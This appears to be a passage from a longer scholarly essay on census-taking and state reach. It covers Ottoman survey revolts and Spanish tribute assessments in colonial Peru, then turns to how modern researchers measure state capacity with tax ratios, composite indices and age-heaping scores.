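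A count shifts power between the ruler, the local elite and the people below them, and whichever of them expects to lose power has a reason to resist. Lords led the Albanian revolt. Ordinary clansmen started the one in Bozok. Dispossessed fief-holders joined it later, but changed sides once they were promised their fiefs back. In Novgorod, the poor opposed a count that the rich accepted.

Bacqué-Grammont warns against explaining the Anatolian revolts by taxation alone. He lists four causes: economic pressure on nomads and their chiefs, growing distance between the nomads and a government of outsiders, the imposition of a stricter form of Islam, and the attraction of Shah Ismail's new state in Iran. He thinks it is too early to rank them, but he is sure nobody in Iran organised the rising of 1526.

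He also points out that no major revolt broke out between 1527 and the end of the century, even though the government had done little about the causes. Officials surveyed Bozok again in 1556 and 1576, so being counted was not enough to make people rebel. The later surveys may have met no major revolt because the chiefs had recovered their income, or because Ottoman troops had killed thousands of the clansmen who might otherwise have fought.

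### Quiet surveys and untaxed towns

Inalcik writes that opposition disturbed the Ottoman surveys only "on rare occasions", and names just Albania and Dulkadir. In both, powerful chiefs led semi-nomadic people who were hard to count and could easily be called to arms. Historians have used hundreds of Ottoman registers, so an account based only on these two revolts would greatly exaggerate how much people resisted being counted.

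A survey that passed quietly is harder to interpret, because chroniclers were more likely to mention a murdered judge than a family that hid in the woods while the clerk was in the village. The Ottomans had a standing term for people and places "outside the register", and the government ordered officials to survey any they found later, so such omissions must have been fairly common. In Karaman, calm may also have depended on letting the chiefs keep their tribes' taxes.

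Low revenue does not always mean weak control either, as the exemption of loyal Konya and Kayseri suggests. The sultan gave local auxiliaries tax privileges in return for their service. Inalcik explains that without these auxiliaries, much of the army would have had to sit idle in hundreds of fortresses. The sultan could withdraw such privileges whenever he wished, at least in principle.

Even so, exemption is not always a sign of firm control. The Ottomans may have needed such favours to keep Konya and Kayseri. The test is whether the sultan could have taxed the inhabitants if he had chosen to. He had their names, but only an attempt to collect would have shown whether they would pay.

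Cyprus provides better evidence that a government could reach people who paid it nothing. In September 1572 the sultan ordered one family in every ten from four Anatolian provinces to move to the island. Officials were to register the families, send them with their tools and excuse them from tax for two years. Few people wanted to leave home, so the officials also had orders to be firm. The decree shows what the government thought it could do with its lists, but not how many families went.

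A province could also be quiet because officials had stopped counting it. According to TKGM, officials did not survey Kirkuk again after 1560 and entered later changes in the old registers. In Bozok, registered men rose to 44,900 in 1576 but numbered only 4,990 in 1642, although the district had become larger. Gülten asks whether the clerks of 1642 missed people. He also describes decades of war, violence, drought and famine, during which almost everyone left the villages for safer places or returned to nomadic life.

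## How far did Spanish tribute counts reach into Peru?

The Inka Empire's rulers already had a census when Spaniards invaded in 1532. Merluzzi, in *Gobernando los Andes*, dates the conquest from that year to 1572, when the last Inka stronghold fell. By then the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, was midway through an inspection of the whole country that set the tribute its Andean communities owed. Ottoman officials usually repeated their counts, but officials in Peru were still quoting Toledo's totals half a century later, when most of the people he had counted had died or left.

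### Counting by knotted cords

Inka officials recorded numbers on quipus, sets of knotted cords. Chiefs in Chucuito, a lordship of seven towns beside Lake Titicaca, still relied on an Inka count four decades after the Spanish invasion (Assadourian 2002, *La política del virrey Toledo sobre el tributo indio*). Most of Chucuito's people were Aymara, who farmed and kept llamas and alpacas. A poorer minority, the Uros, lived largely by fishing. The cords recorded about 15,800 Aymara and 4,100 Uro tributaries, the men who owed tribute.

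From the 1550s Chucuito sent 500 men a year to the silver mines at Potosí, and the chiefs divided that number among the towns using population counts recorded on knotted cords. Juli had 20.5 per cent of the Aymara on the cords and supplied 20.4 per cent of the miners, and the other towns' shares matched almost as closely. But the counts dated from before the invasion. Men who stayed at home were supposed to pay one peso each, but each group's share of the total still followed the old counts, so some men paid less than a peso while others in the town of Zepita paid three.

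The Spaniards also kept on the men who could read the cords. Toledo's inspectors listed Chucuito's two chief cord-keepers and 14 local accountants as exempt from tribute.

### Tribute for the conquerors

Francisco Pizarro, who led the invasion, rewarded his followers with encomiendas, grants of the tribute that particular communities owed to the king. Diego Gavilán, one of his original companions, received the encomienda of Pairija, between Lima and Cusco. Pizarro's title gave Gavilán 1,039 tribute payers, according to the register that Presta (1991) published in *La tasa toledana del repartimiento de Pairija*.

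A grant could specify the number of men without limiting what their new lord took from them. De la Puente Brunke (1991) writes in *Un documento de interés en torno al tributo indígena* that there were practically no official assessments before 1548, and that nothing checked the Spaniards' demands for goods and labour. Much of this income was close to plunder, even if it came every year. The church eventually treated some of it as theft. Tapia Franco (2021) writes in *De la salvación individual al buen gobierno colonial* that by 1560 the prevailing view among the clergy was that a conqueror could not receive absolution until he had repaid excessive tribute. One Lima grant-holder, Antonio del Solar, left 5,000 gold pesos to the people of his two encomiendas.

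Pedro de la Gasca, who restored order after a civil war among the conquerors, commissioned the first general assessment at the end of the 1540s. His officials recorded 14,176 married men in Chucuito in 1549. Andrien (1986), in *El corregidor de indios, la corrupción y el Estado virreinal en Perú*, says that the grant-holders were able to sabotage this assessment and another in 1559. Officials hardly consulted the people who had to pay. In 1562 chiefs at Huánuco, in the central highlands, told an inspector that they had heard of their assessment only when officials announced it, and that many of their people then ran away.

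### How Toledo's system worked

Toledo arrived in Peru in 1569 with instructions to send more silver to Spain. From 1570 to 1575 he travelled through the country while teams of inspectors counted its people.

One inspection team's register, for Pairija, lists 1,511 tributaries, men between 18 and 50 who were fit to pay. It also lists 512 older or disabled men, 2,077 boys, and 5,543 women and girls, for a total of 9,643 people. The inspectors had found 472 more tributaries than Pizarro had granted (the register gives the difference as 142). Toledo left open whether the extra men belonged to Gavilán or to the king, and let Gavilán collect tribute from them in the meantime.

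The inspectors also resettled the people from 24 villages into five planned towns, with three priests instead of two. The Spaniards called such a town a *reducción*. A collector or a priest could then find far more people in one place, at least for as long as they stayed there.

After exempting 11 chiefs, the officials charged the remaining 1,500 men four pesos each, or 6,000 pesos a year. These were assayed pesos, each worth about one and a half ordinary pesos. The men owed 4,125 pesos in silver and the rest in cloth, maize, wheat, potatoes and 1,509 chickens, all at fixed prices. They handed over the crops at harvest and paid everything else in two halves, in June and at Christmas. They also had to take turns working at the mercury mine of Huancavelica. Refiners needed mercury to extract silver from the poorer ores at Potosí, and Toledo drafted workers for both mines under a system called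 the *mita*.

Toledo placed 80 district magistrates, the *corregidores de indios*, over the towns to replace the grant-holders as tribute collectors. A magistrate had to announce the sum a month before it was due. The local chiefs, or kurakas, collected it and brought it to the main town, where the magistrate received it in front of the parish priest. He paid local salaries from it and sent the rest to the grant-holder or the nearest royal treasury.

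The magistrate also had to keep a list of inhabitants from the parish records, update the tribute list and the assessment every three years, and deposit copies with the treasury. A community that had lost people could ask for a new count sooner. The magistrate posted a bond against any shortfall, and when he left office his successor held an inquiry into his conduct. If magistrates had followed these rules, Peru would have had better records than most of the Ottoman provinces.

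The levy was part tax and part tribute. Officials set a rate for each man by rule, but they assessed a total for the whole community and left the kurakas to collect it.

Tribute for the viceroyalty totalled 1,384,228 assayed pesos a year, according to a summary of the assessments in de la Puente Brunke's article. Priests' salaries took 20 per cent and judges' salaries 13 per cent. After smaller payments to chiefs, churches and hospitals, 859,535 pesos remained. Only 236,356 of that came from communities that paid the king directly, and most of the rest went to grant-holders. The king's own income was about a sixth of what his officials demanded from Andeans, so his treasury accounts would badly understate the levy.

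The summary gives sums of money but not the number of tributaries. Men in Pairija owed four pesos each, and Andrien puts the average at five to six. At four to six pesos each, the total sum would have come from between 230,000 and 350,000 tributaries.

### Why did Chucuito's tribute almost quadruple?

After an inspection in 1567, Chucuito owed 22,000 pesos a year. Toledo's inspectors counted it again in late 1572 and proposed 92,000. Toledo set the tribute at 80,000, about 3.6 times the old figure. Assadourian's data make it possible to ask where the extra money was supposed to come from.

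| Count of Chucuito | Men recorded |
|---|---|
| Inka cords, before 1532 | About 19,900 |
| 1549 | 14,176 (married men only) |
| 1567 | 12,836 |
| 1572–74 | 17,053 |

Between the last two counts, the number of men rose by a third, while the charge per man rose from about 1.7 to 4.7 pesos. At the old rate, the extra men would have raised the total to only about 29,000 pesos.

Even the extra men are doubtful, because a population that had been shrinking for decades can't have grown by a third in six years. Either the inspector of 1567 missed a great many people or Toledo's inspectors counted men who were not there, and probably both happened. The later figure includes about 2,000 men who lived outside the province, some as far away as Cusco (the 1567 figure also included an unstated number of absent men). When a new team checked the papers in the early 1580s, it found that the assessment charged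 711 more men than Toledo's register contained.

The inspectors broke the new assessment into four main parts, which add up to slightly more than 80,000 pesos.

| Part | Assayed pesos | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mine labour | 24,000 | Send 1,000 men a year to Potosí, each of whom owed 24 pesos |
| Cloth | 23,469 | Weave 7,823 pieces, compared with 1,600 before |
| Silver | 28,142 | Pay just under 2 pesos for most Aymara men at home, and less for most Uros |
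| Rich herders | 5,000 | Pay 3 pesos or more for each herd of at least 50 animals |

Only the last part, the levy on herders, was a direct charge on wealth that the inspectors had discovered. They made the chiefs declare the large herds, asked other informants for separate lists, and then sent people to count the animals in secret. This produced a list of 1,000 owners, and after the inspectors published it, another 258 came to light, with 23,435 animals between them. The inspectors still believed that people had declared no more than a tenth of their livestock. The levy was only about 6 per cent of the assessment, and it disappeared within a few years.

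The inspectors also justified the increase by telling the people of Chucuito that neighbouring communities were poorer and already paid much more. If that was true, part of the rise corrected an old assessment that had been too low. But the inspectors had an interest in saying this, and Assadourian does not test the claim.

The mine and cloth quotas together made up nearly 60 per cent of the total, and people had to do extra work to meet them. Toledo had raised the Potosí draft from 500 men to 1,000 when he passed through in 1572, and his inspectors added 100 to replace those who died, fell ill or fled. The proportion of registered men who had to go each year rose from 2.9 to 6.5 per cent. The inspectors estimated that a woman needed about six weeks to weave half a piece of cloth. At that speed, the cloth quota would have occupied nearly 2,000 women all year.

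Force also played a part, though mostly in the background. In March 1574 the inspectors called the chiefs and some 10,000 commoners to a meeting at Juli to discuss how to divide the tribute. They did not mention that Toledo had already decided to raise it so steeply, and announced the new total only three weeks later.

Chucuito's chiefs could then bargain over how their people would pay, but not over how much. In 1578 Toledo doubled the draft again, to 2,200 men, and reduced what each miner owed to about 14 pesos. Assadourian thinks the chiefs had asked for this because the poorer miners could not save 24 pesos in a year. By about 1580 a third assessment had cut the cloth to 2,367 pieces and dropped the levy on herders, but the total was still 80,000 pesos. Assadourian suspects that protests led to this assessment, though he has not found the original order.

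The increase therefore mainly measures how much labour Toledo was able to redirect to mines and looms. It is a less useful measure of what he received, since he admitted in his 1578 order that the miners were not paying in full or on time.

### Receipts that no longer followed the population

To test how well the system worked after Toledo left, Andrien compared the number of tributaries in the Lima treasury district with the tribute that reached the treasury. Lima should have been the easiest district to supervise, because the viceroy and the auditors were in the city of Lima. The number of tributaries in the district fell from 30,394 in 1580 to 14,690 in 1630. If magistrates had kept their lists up to date, receipts should have fallen at a similar pace.

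The next table averages Andrien's yearly receipts by decade, in ordinary pesos. The receipts cover only the communities that paid the king directly.

| Decade | Tributaries at its start | Average royal receipts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1580s | 30,394 | 14,193 |
| 1590s | 25,773 | 18,920 |
| 1600s | 22,124 | 9,637 |
| 1610s | 19,147 | 8,851 |
| 1620s | 16,703 | 12,727 |

Receipts rose in the 1590s and again in the 1620s, although the number of tributaries fell throughout. Yearly receipts varied much more, from 3,522 pesos in 1590 to 51,542 in 1595. Andrien calculated a correlation of only 0.27 between yearly receipts and the number of tributaries (a value of 1 would mean they moved exactly together). He concluded that Toledo's system was in ruins by the start of the seventeenth century, and that the magistrates' corruption and incompetence were the most plausible explanation.

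The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the population figures are projections from scattered counts. They fall smoothly from year to year, and they cover the whole district, including people who paid private grant-holders. Even an honest magistrate would have lowered the correlation by sending two years' tribute at once. Late payment cannot easily explain the differences between whole decades, though some of the recovery in the 1620s may have been payment of old debts, since the viceroy had sent inspectors to collect arrears in 1619.

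Andrien also gives examples of single communities. The magistrate of Chancay sent 37 pesos from the village of Aucayama in 1610, and his successor sent 1,200 ten years later. The two sums are unlikely to have come from the same honestly kept list.

Farther from Lima, the treasury recorded large tribute debts. By 1630 the auditor Francisco López de Caravantes put unpaid tribute in the viceroyalty at 1,654,057 assayed pesos, about ten times the 162,430 pesos listed as collected. More than a million pesos of this was owed in the Potosí region, and most of the rest around Cusco and La Paz. Some of the debts were decades old, and the officials responsible had often died or moved away. By 1663 investigators had found debts of 2,449,286 pesos dating from the beginning of the century.

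Andrien treats the arrears as evidence of fraud, and some surely were. One magistrate of Chucuito left office owing 40,000 pesos. But officials calculated arrears by subtracting what they received from the amount assessed. If the assessment still included men who had died, part of the debt was money that nobody could have collected or stolen. We therefore cannot tell from the total how much of the shortfall in the king's income was theft.

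Another of Caravantes's figures suggests that some of the information was more than fifty years old. Citing him, Andrien gives a breakdown of 1,384,228 pesos of tribute supposedly collected in Peru in 1632. The total is the same as in Toledo's assessment of the 1570s, and the amounts for priests, magistrates and chiefs match to within ten pesos. Somebody had evidently mistaken the amount assessed for the amount collected. In 1603 someone had already added a warning to the summary that de la Puente Brunke published, saying that later reductions had changed the amounts.

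### Who gained from an inaccurate list?

Epidemics killed many of the people on the lists, and others fled. A man who left his assigned town could legally claim the status of *forastero*, or outsider, which lowered his tribute and exempted him from mine labour. Farmers, mine owners and workshop owners were glad to hire him. The viceroy Luis de Velasco wrote in 1604 that people were hiding in the mountains and scrub to escape work and ill-treatment, and that the resettlement towns were emptying. His successors ordered magistrates to bring the outsiders back, without much effect.

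People had begun to flee well before the system decayed. At the Juli meeting of 1574, Chucuito's chiefs said nearly 4,000 of their people were living elsewhere and paying no tribute. To make up for it, the chiefs had families weave extra cloth for Spanish merchants. The inspectors accused the chiefs of keeping the money for themselves, but Assadourian finds the chiefs more believable.

When people left and the assessment stayed the same, those who remained had to pay more. Towards 1600 a Chucuito chief named Carlos Visa complained that his province was sending more than 20 per cent of its tributaries to Potosí. The draft of 2,200 men had been less than 13 per cent of the men Toledo's inspectors registered, and it would exceed 20 per cent only if fewer than 11,000 tributaries remained. Visa was asking for relief, however, and had reason to exaggerate.

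The magistrates were supposed to correct the lists, but many profited from leaving them wrong. Their legal salary was 800 to 1,200 pesos a year, but one contemporary thought an enterprising and unscrupulous magistrate could make as much as 30,000. He could leave living men off the list and keep what they paid, or keep dead and absent men on it and make the survivors pay for them. The first fraud makes the list too short and the second makes it too long, so a historian can't correct for corruption by adding or subtracting a percentage.

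The safeguards often strengthened the magistrates' local ties. Few magistrates could afford the bond, so they asked merchants and landowners to guarantee it and then owed these men favours, such as temporary native labour. The successor who investigated a departing magistrate often hoped to continue the same business. In 1617 and 1620 the viceroy Esquilache tried to close this loophole by making magistrates hand over their accounts and the king's money before the inquiry began. Offenders risked up to six years of exile in wartime Chile.

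### What can a second count prove?

A single count is good evidence about the year officials made it. Toledo's inspectors could gather thousands of people at Juli, move 24 villages into five towns and replace a division of labour that dated from Inka times. This required a government with considerable reach, but the inspectors still depended on what people told them.

The chiefs at Juli were asked whether to go on using the Inka cords or to divide the tribute by the new register. Martín Cari, the senior chief, preferred the cords. He argued that war and death had affected all seven towns alike, so any town whose share of the population had fallen must have hidden people, and the new register would reward it for cheating. Martín Cusi, the other leading chief, also believed that the towns had hidden people from the inspectors, but he replied that disease and flight had hurt some towns more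 than others. The chiefs of Pomata recalled that Hernando Pizarro and other captains had burned more than 600 of their people in a hall.

The inspectors chose to use their own register, and for every 1,000 miners, Pomata now had to send 144 instead of 190, and Ilave 130 instead of 92. Part of the change came from including the Uros, whom the chiefs had left out of their calculation. If Cari was right, Pomata had succeeded in hiding some of its men, but if Cusi was right, it had spent about twenty years sending miners on behalf of men who had died. One register could not settle the matter, but a second count by different officials, using different informants, might have done so, just as the secret count of livestock exposed some of the hidden herds.

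Regular recounts would also have shown whether officials could still find the same people, and whether the government changed its demands when the population changed. A reduction is especially good evidence of such adjustment, because the treasury gives up income and has to make its collectors obey the lower figure. Viceroys ordered reductions after the epidemics of the 1590s, so officials could still correct the assessments when somebody in Lima insisted. In Yauyos, a highland province in the Lima district, officials revised the assessment only twice between 1600 and 1662, lowering it both times, but the population kept falling in between.

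## How do researchers measure a state's reach today?

Andrien could test Toledo's system by comparing one district's receipts with its population. Researchers who compare 150 modern countries can't examine each country's tax collectors, so they use whatever figures exist for most countries and years. They have tried tax totals, expert ratings, census dates, land registers and the last digits of people's ages.

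### Three readings and a rival definition

In *State Infrastructural Power*, Soifer separated three readings of Mann's concept, and each calls for a different measurement. The invented ruler of 1,000 villages, in the year his tax collection became routine, can illustrate all three.

| Reading | What a researcher would ask | The ruler in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of the centre | What does the government have to work with? | 46,000 coins a year and a staff of clerks |
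| Reach across territory | Where do its institutions operate? | 900 of the 1,000 villages are in the register |
| Effects on society | What do people do because of it? | Registered households pay 42,000 of the 45,000 coins due |

A state could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Soifer suggested that a state needs some of each, and that anyone who could put numbers on them should multiply them, so that a state with no reach would score zero however rich it was. He also noticed that the measures are inconsistent, because a government has its capabilities and offices before it acts, but researchers can judge its effects on society only afterwards.

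Lindvall and Teorell (2017), in *State Capacity as Power*, define state capacity differently, as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

Suppose two governments order parents to register births. In the first country, 90 per cent of parents comply, but 80 per cent would have registered births anyway because schools ask for the certificate. In the second, 50 per cent comply, but only 5 per cent would have registered births without the order. The first country has the more complete register, but the second government's order had a larger effect, raising registration by 45 percentage points compared with 10 in the first.

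Capacity in this sense cannot be measured directly, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the same order. Lindvall and Teorell therefore recommend measuring the resources that make policies work, chiefly revenue, trained officials and information. They accept that a state may have these resources and use them badly, and admit that their definition makes it hard to compare countries such as North Korea and Sweden, whose governments want very different things.

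In this scheme, revenue is a resource that a state uses to gain control, whereas in the claim about conquerors it is evidence that officials have already reached the taxpayers. Tax revenue can be both, but a large foreign grant gives a government the resource without its officials having to reach anyone.

### Tax ratios

The most common measures of state capacity are based on tax. The simplest divides a country's tax revenue by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. In *Tax Man Cometh*, Weller and Ziegler (2008) consider this too coarse, because nearly any state can collect customs duties at a port. They prefer to measure the share of total tax revenue that comes from personal and corporate income taxes. The two measures can rank countries in opposite orders, as these invented figures show.

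| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customs duties | 150 | 30 |
| Sales taxes | 50 | 40 |
| Income taxes | 50 | 80 |
| Total tax revenue | 250 | 150 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 25% | 15% |
| Income taxes as a share of tax revenue | 20% | 53% |

Country A collects more revenue, but most of it could come from a few customs houses. Country B relies more on income tax, so its government has to know what people and companies earn. Taxing income at source was Mann's first example of infrastructural power, so the income-tax share of revenue is closer to his concept than total revenue is.

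The share has its own faults. A government that collected 2 per cent of GDP, half of it from income taxes, would score almost as well as Country B. Corporate tax can also come from a few large firms, and oil money can distort either ratio. Weller and Ziegler expect data to be missing more often for weak states, which would leave the weakest states out of the comparison.

A low ratio may also be a choice. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), point out that once a state is good at collecting tax, the amount it collects reflects what its politicians decide to charge. Some researchers try to account for this by comparing a country's actual revenue with what one would expect from the structure of its economy. Weller and Ziegler object that a country with heavy foreign trade could look capable on this measure merely by taxing imports. Hanson and Sigman found that the measure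 correlates only weakly with their own index.

### Hanson and Sigman's index

Hanson and Sigman treat capacity as something hidden that shows up in many imperfect signs, much as a teacher might judge a pupil's ability from marks in several exams. They chose 21 indicators of a state's ability to raise revenue, use force and administer. These include tax ratios, military spending, how often a country holds a census, and expert ratings of its bureaucracy. Their statistical model assumes that

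indicator = constant + (weight × capacity) + error

for every country and year. The constant and the weight differ from one indicator to the next but stay the same over time, and the computer estimates them together with each country's capacity. The method can handle gaps in the data, which is important because a typical country has only 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year. The result is 8,254 yearly scores from 1960 to 2015, running from −2.31 to 2.96.

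They left out outcomes such as literacy and infant mortality because a government may have chosen not to spend money on schools or clinics. In Soifer's terms, they measured the capabilities of the centre and some of its territorial reach, but not its effects on society.

The scores look sensible. Between 1975 and 2015 they rose most in Uganda, Bolivia, Rwanda, Lesotho and Nicaragua, and fell most in Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq. Singapore's score was among the 25 highest in 2015, so the index does not simply measure democracy.

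A more demanding check uses an experiment by other researchers, who posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see whether the postal service would return them. About 60 per cent came back, after an average of 228 days. Among countries with similar incomes, a capacity score one point higher was associated with a return rate 21 percentage points higher and returns about 69 days faster. Even this small task requires a clerk far from the capital to follow a rule when no senior official is watching.

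### The quality of a state's records

Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, measure only one of Lindvall and Teorell's resources, information. They argue that researchers who judge capacity by its results cannot then use it to explain those results, and that nearly every kind of policy needs information of some sort. Their index covers 85 states from 1789 and has five components:

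- whether the state has ever set up a statistical agency
- whether it keeps a civil register of births and other events in people's lives
- whether it keeps a population register, a permanently updated record of every person in the territory
- how recently it held a census, and of what kind
- how recently it published a statistical yearbook

The *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019) from STANCE, the Lund University research programme that produced the data, gives 30 points to a census that draws on a continuously updated population register, 20 to a modern census that records each individual, and 10 to an older kind of count. After ten years without another census, the score falls by one point a year. A country that held a modern census in 1980 and then stopped would still have 20 points in 1990, but 10 in 2000 and none in 2010. By this rule Toledo's count of Peru, if it qualified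 as a census, would have scored zero by about 1595, though officials went on quoting its totals long after that.

A statistical method from educational testing then combines the five components. It treats each institution as an exam question, and institutions that few countries have count as harder questions.

Some of the coding rules are debatable. A country keeps its credit for a statistical agency even if the government later abolishes the agency, as happened in France, Germany and Denmark. Parish registers count in the Nordic countries, where the church was part of the state, but not in the Catholic world. The rule on registers makes sense, because a government can use a priest's list of baptisms only if the priest will show it. But in some Catholic countries officials did use such lists, as Toledo's magistrates were supposed to do.

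The index also mixes records that serve different purposes. A census can show that 40,000 people live in a district without helping a tax collector find any one of them. *Going the Last Mile* (2025), on pensions and other welfare programmes in Latin America, cites Scott and his co-writers for a stricter standard, the ability to locate each citizen "uniquely and unambiguously". Of the records in the index, only the population register clearly meets that standard.

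Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya use cadastres (land records) instead. In a 2017 article they used the history of governments' cadastres to try to explain how well those governments provide public goods. Lindvall and Teorell summarise another of their arguments as the claim that states need both "teeth" (force) and "eyes" (information). A cadastre is a good sign of "eyes" in a farming country, since officials have to visit the fields to make one. Cadastres also let researchers look further back than modern tax statistics do, but they reveal less about people who own no land.

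Better records seem to help governments raise money. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) combines statistics from many countries with detailed histories of Argentina and Chile, and concludes that states with accurate information about their people, territory and economy are better at raising revenue. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that Napoleon's government began in France, argues that the effects of such a register may be limited to the local level when politics is unstable. If so, a conqueror could survey the land well and improve collection in the villages but see little change in his own treasury, because the years after a conquest are seldom stable.

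### What people's ages reveal

*The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang 2013) linked the accuracy of censuses to the presence of the state. A woman of 38 or 43 may tell a census clerk she is 40 if nobody has ever needed her exact age, but she would probably give it in a country where schools, pension offices and identity cards all depend on her date of birth. By 2017, Lee and Zhang had turned this idea into a measure of legibility, based on how heavily reported ages cluster on numbers ending in 0 and 5.

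If everyone reported their age correctly, about 10 per cent of ages should end in each digit. Suppose that in one census 25 per cent of ages end in 0, 20 per cent end in 5, and the other eight digits share the remaining 55 per cent equally.

| Last digit of age | Share of people | Distance from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 15 |
| 5 | 20% | 10 |
| Each of the other eight | 6.875% | 3.125, or 25 for all eight |

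The distances add up to 50. The score is half of that, 25, which means at least a quarter of the people would have to report a different digit to make the shares equal. Halving is necessary because each misplaced person counts twice, as one too many under 0 or 5 and one too few under another digit. The score would be 0 if all ten digits were equally common and 90 if everybody gave an age ending in 0.

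This simple version makes an accurate census score slightly worse than it should. Most populations have more people aged 30 than 39, because some people die in between and birth rates change. If each year's age group were 2 per cent smaller than the one before, and the count began at age 10, the score would be about 2.5 even if nobody had misreported their age.

The full Myers index, which demographers have long used for this purpose, reduces the natural surplus of low digits by giving less weight to the youngest ages. In its usual form, people aged 10 have a weight of 1, people aged 11 a weight of 2, and so on up to 10 for everyone aged 19 or older. The rest of the calculation is the same.

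The index's great advantage is that no expert or government has to rate anybody's performance. A ministry could invent a tax total, but it probably wouldn't think to adjust the last digits of people's ages. Even so, *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) separates officials' ability to collect data from what happens to the figures as they move up the bureaucracy, and uses the quality of age data to estimate that ability.

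It is less certain that rounded ages measure the state at all. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari point out that economic historians usually take them as a sign that people were bad with numbers, while political scientists and social historians put more emphasis on the state or on culture. A woman who learned arithmetic in a church school might know her exact age without ever meeting an official. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could compare districts with similar schools and check whether rounding fell more where the government had introduced birth certificates.

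The measure also excludes the people a census failed to reach. When the four hill lords turned back the invented ruler's clerks, they kept the census out of the villages where people probably had the least reason to know their ages. The ages the clerks did record would therefore make his state look more thorough than it was.

### Where the measures agree

Hanson and Sigman report how closely each indicator follows their index. A negative correlation means the indicator tends to fall as the index rises.

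| Indicator | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| World Bank rating of statistical systems | 0.83 |
| Expert rating of the bureaucracy | 0.81 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Brambor and colleagues' information capacity | 0.66 |
| Census frequency | 0.59 |
| Income taxes as a share of tax revenue | 0.57 |
| Soldiers per 1,000 people | 0.26 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | 0.03 |
| Trade taxes as a share of tax revenue | −0.67 |

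All of these went into the index, so some agreement was guaranteed, but the differences are still informative. Tax as a share of GDP correlates slightly better with the index than the income-tax share that Weller and Ziegler prefer, and heavy dependence on trade taxes indicates weakness as reliably as high revenue indicates strength. But even the tax ratio accounts for only about 44 per cent of the variation in the scores (the square of its 0.66 correlation), so a country can rank much higher or lower on tax revenue than on the index.

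The number of soldiers and police officers is a poor measure of a state's reach, since a large garrison may show that the conqueror expects trouble. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak governments and governments at war hire more of both, and that organisation and equipment may matter more than numbers. This fits Mann's point that troops control daily life only close to where they are stationed.

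Comparisons with measures from outside the index are more convincing, though not all of them are independent. The index has a correlation of 0.91 with the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, but that rating draws on some of the same sources. Its correlation with the logarithm of the Myers index is −0.74 across 345 observations, which means that people in countries with higher capacity scores tend to give more exact ages. This is better evidence, because experts' opinions of a government cannot affect the ages that villagers report.

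States that score high on the index also tend to be rich. The index correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per person, more strongly than with any of the tax measures. Perhaps capable states make countries rich, or rich countries can afford better officials. The experts may also rate the governments of rich countries generously. Weller and Ziegler warn that surveys of business people measure how pleasant a country is for investors, and that a state can be effective at enforcing rules that investors dislike.

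Brambor and colleagues found that states improved their information capacity as more people gained the vote, but not as political competition increased. Earlier research on tax-raising had found a different pattern, and Brambor and colleagues conclude that the parts of state capacity have different origins, even though they now tend to occur together.

None of these data sets describes the present. The index of capacity stops in 2015. The data on information capacity also stop in 2015 and were last updated in May 2019, according to QoG's *Information Capacity Dataset*, a page in a Swedish data catalogue. Our World in Data's *Country has a civil register* gives December 2026 as the expected date of its next update.

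### Does "state capacity" name one thing?

Kocher (2010) argues in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* that no single cause lies behind the term "state capacity." It makes sense to ask whether somebody can solve equations or play basketball, but not what their capacity is in general. He also thinks the term often produces circular explanations. If a writer says that an insurgency broke out in Afghanistan because the state had low capacity, the relevant capacity must be the capacity to prevent insurgencies, so the explanation only repeats that one broke out.

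Kocher found at least five meanings of a "strong" state in the literature: centralisation, wealth or the ability to raise it, a professional bureaucracy, few checks on the ruler, and powerful armed forces. He saw no reason to expect them to occur together. The communist states of the twentieth century, for instance, had strong security forces but lower incomes than the advanced industrial countries. Having few checks on the ruler is close to Mann's despotic power, so a score that included all five meanings would combine the two kinds of power that Mann wanted to separate.

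Hanson and Sigman partly answer him. They looked for separate dimensions of revenue, force and administration, but only a model with one dimension worked consistently. They conclude that the three support one another in practice. This is reasonable, but failing to separate the three statistically does not prove that they are one, since general prosperity could make all the indicators rise together. The number of dimensions they find also seems to depend on the data and the method. Soifer (2012) reports in *Measuring State Capacity in Contemporary Latin America* that Hanson and Sigman identified six distinct aspects of capacity in an earlier version of their work, from 2011.

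The objection matters less for the question about conquerors. Kocher studies what causes civil wars, and a circular cause explains nothing. Someone asking whether a ruler governs a valley needs only a reliable sign, just as a fever can show that a patient is ill without explaining why. But Kocher's demand to know exactly what the state can do still applies. Good tax receipts are a sign that officials can collect tax, and showing that they can also settle a boundary dispute or raise recruits takes further evidence.

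The choice of formula can also change which state ranks higher. Soifer scores a state on security, extraction and administration, and multiplies the three scores because he thinks a state that lacks one of these capacities is weak however strong the other two are. Suppose one state scores 0.9 on security, 0.9 on administration and 0.1 on extraction, while another scores 0.6 on all three. Averaging the scores puts the first state slightly ahead, by 0.63 to 0.60, but multiplying them puts the second ahead, by 0.22 to 0.08.

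Multiplying the scores understates the capacity of a ruler who could collect tax but has chosen not to. Kurtz and Schrank (2012), in *Capturing State Strength*, describe the general problem. When officials carry out a policy, an observer learns only that they have at least the ability it requires. Only a demand that strains the officials shows the limit of their ability.

Kurtz and Schrank also suggest a way to find out whether officials follow orders when they have reason to lie about it. Researchers divide officials at random into two groups and give both the same list of harmless statements, but add a sensitive one to the second group's list, for example that the official knows of colleagues who take payments for special treatment. The officials say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can identify what any one person admitted. If the average is 1.7 statements in the first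 group and 2.0 in the second, about 30 per cent of officials know of such payments. William's second group of commissioners had a similar task but relied on public oaths.

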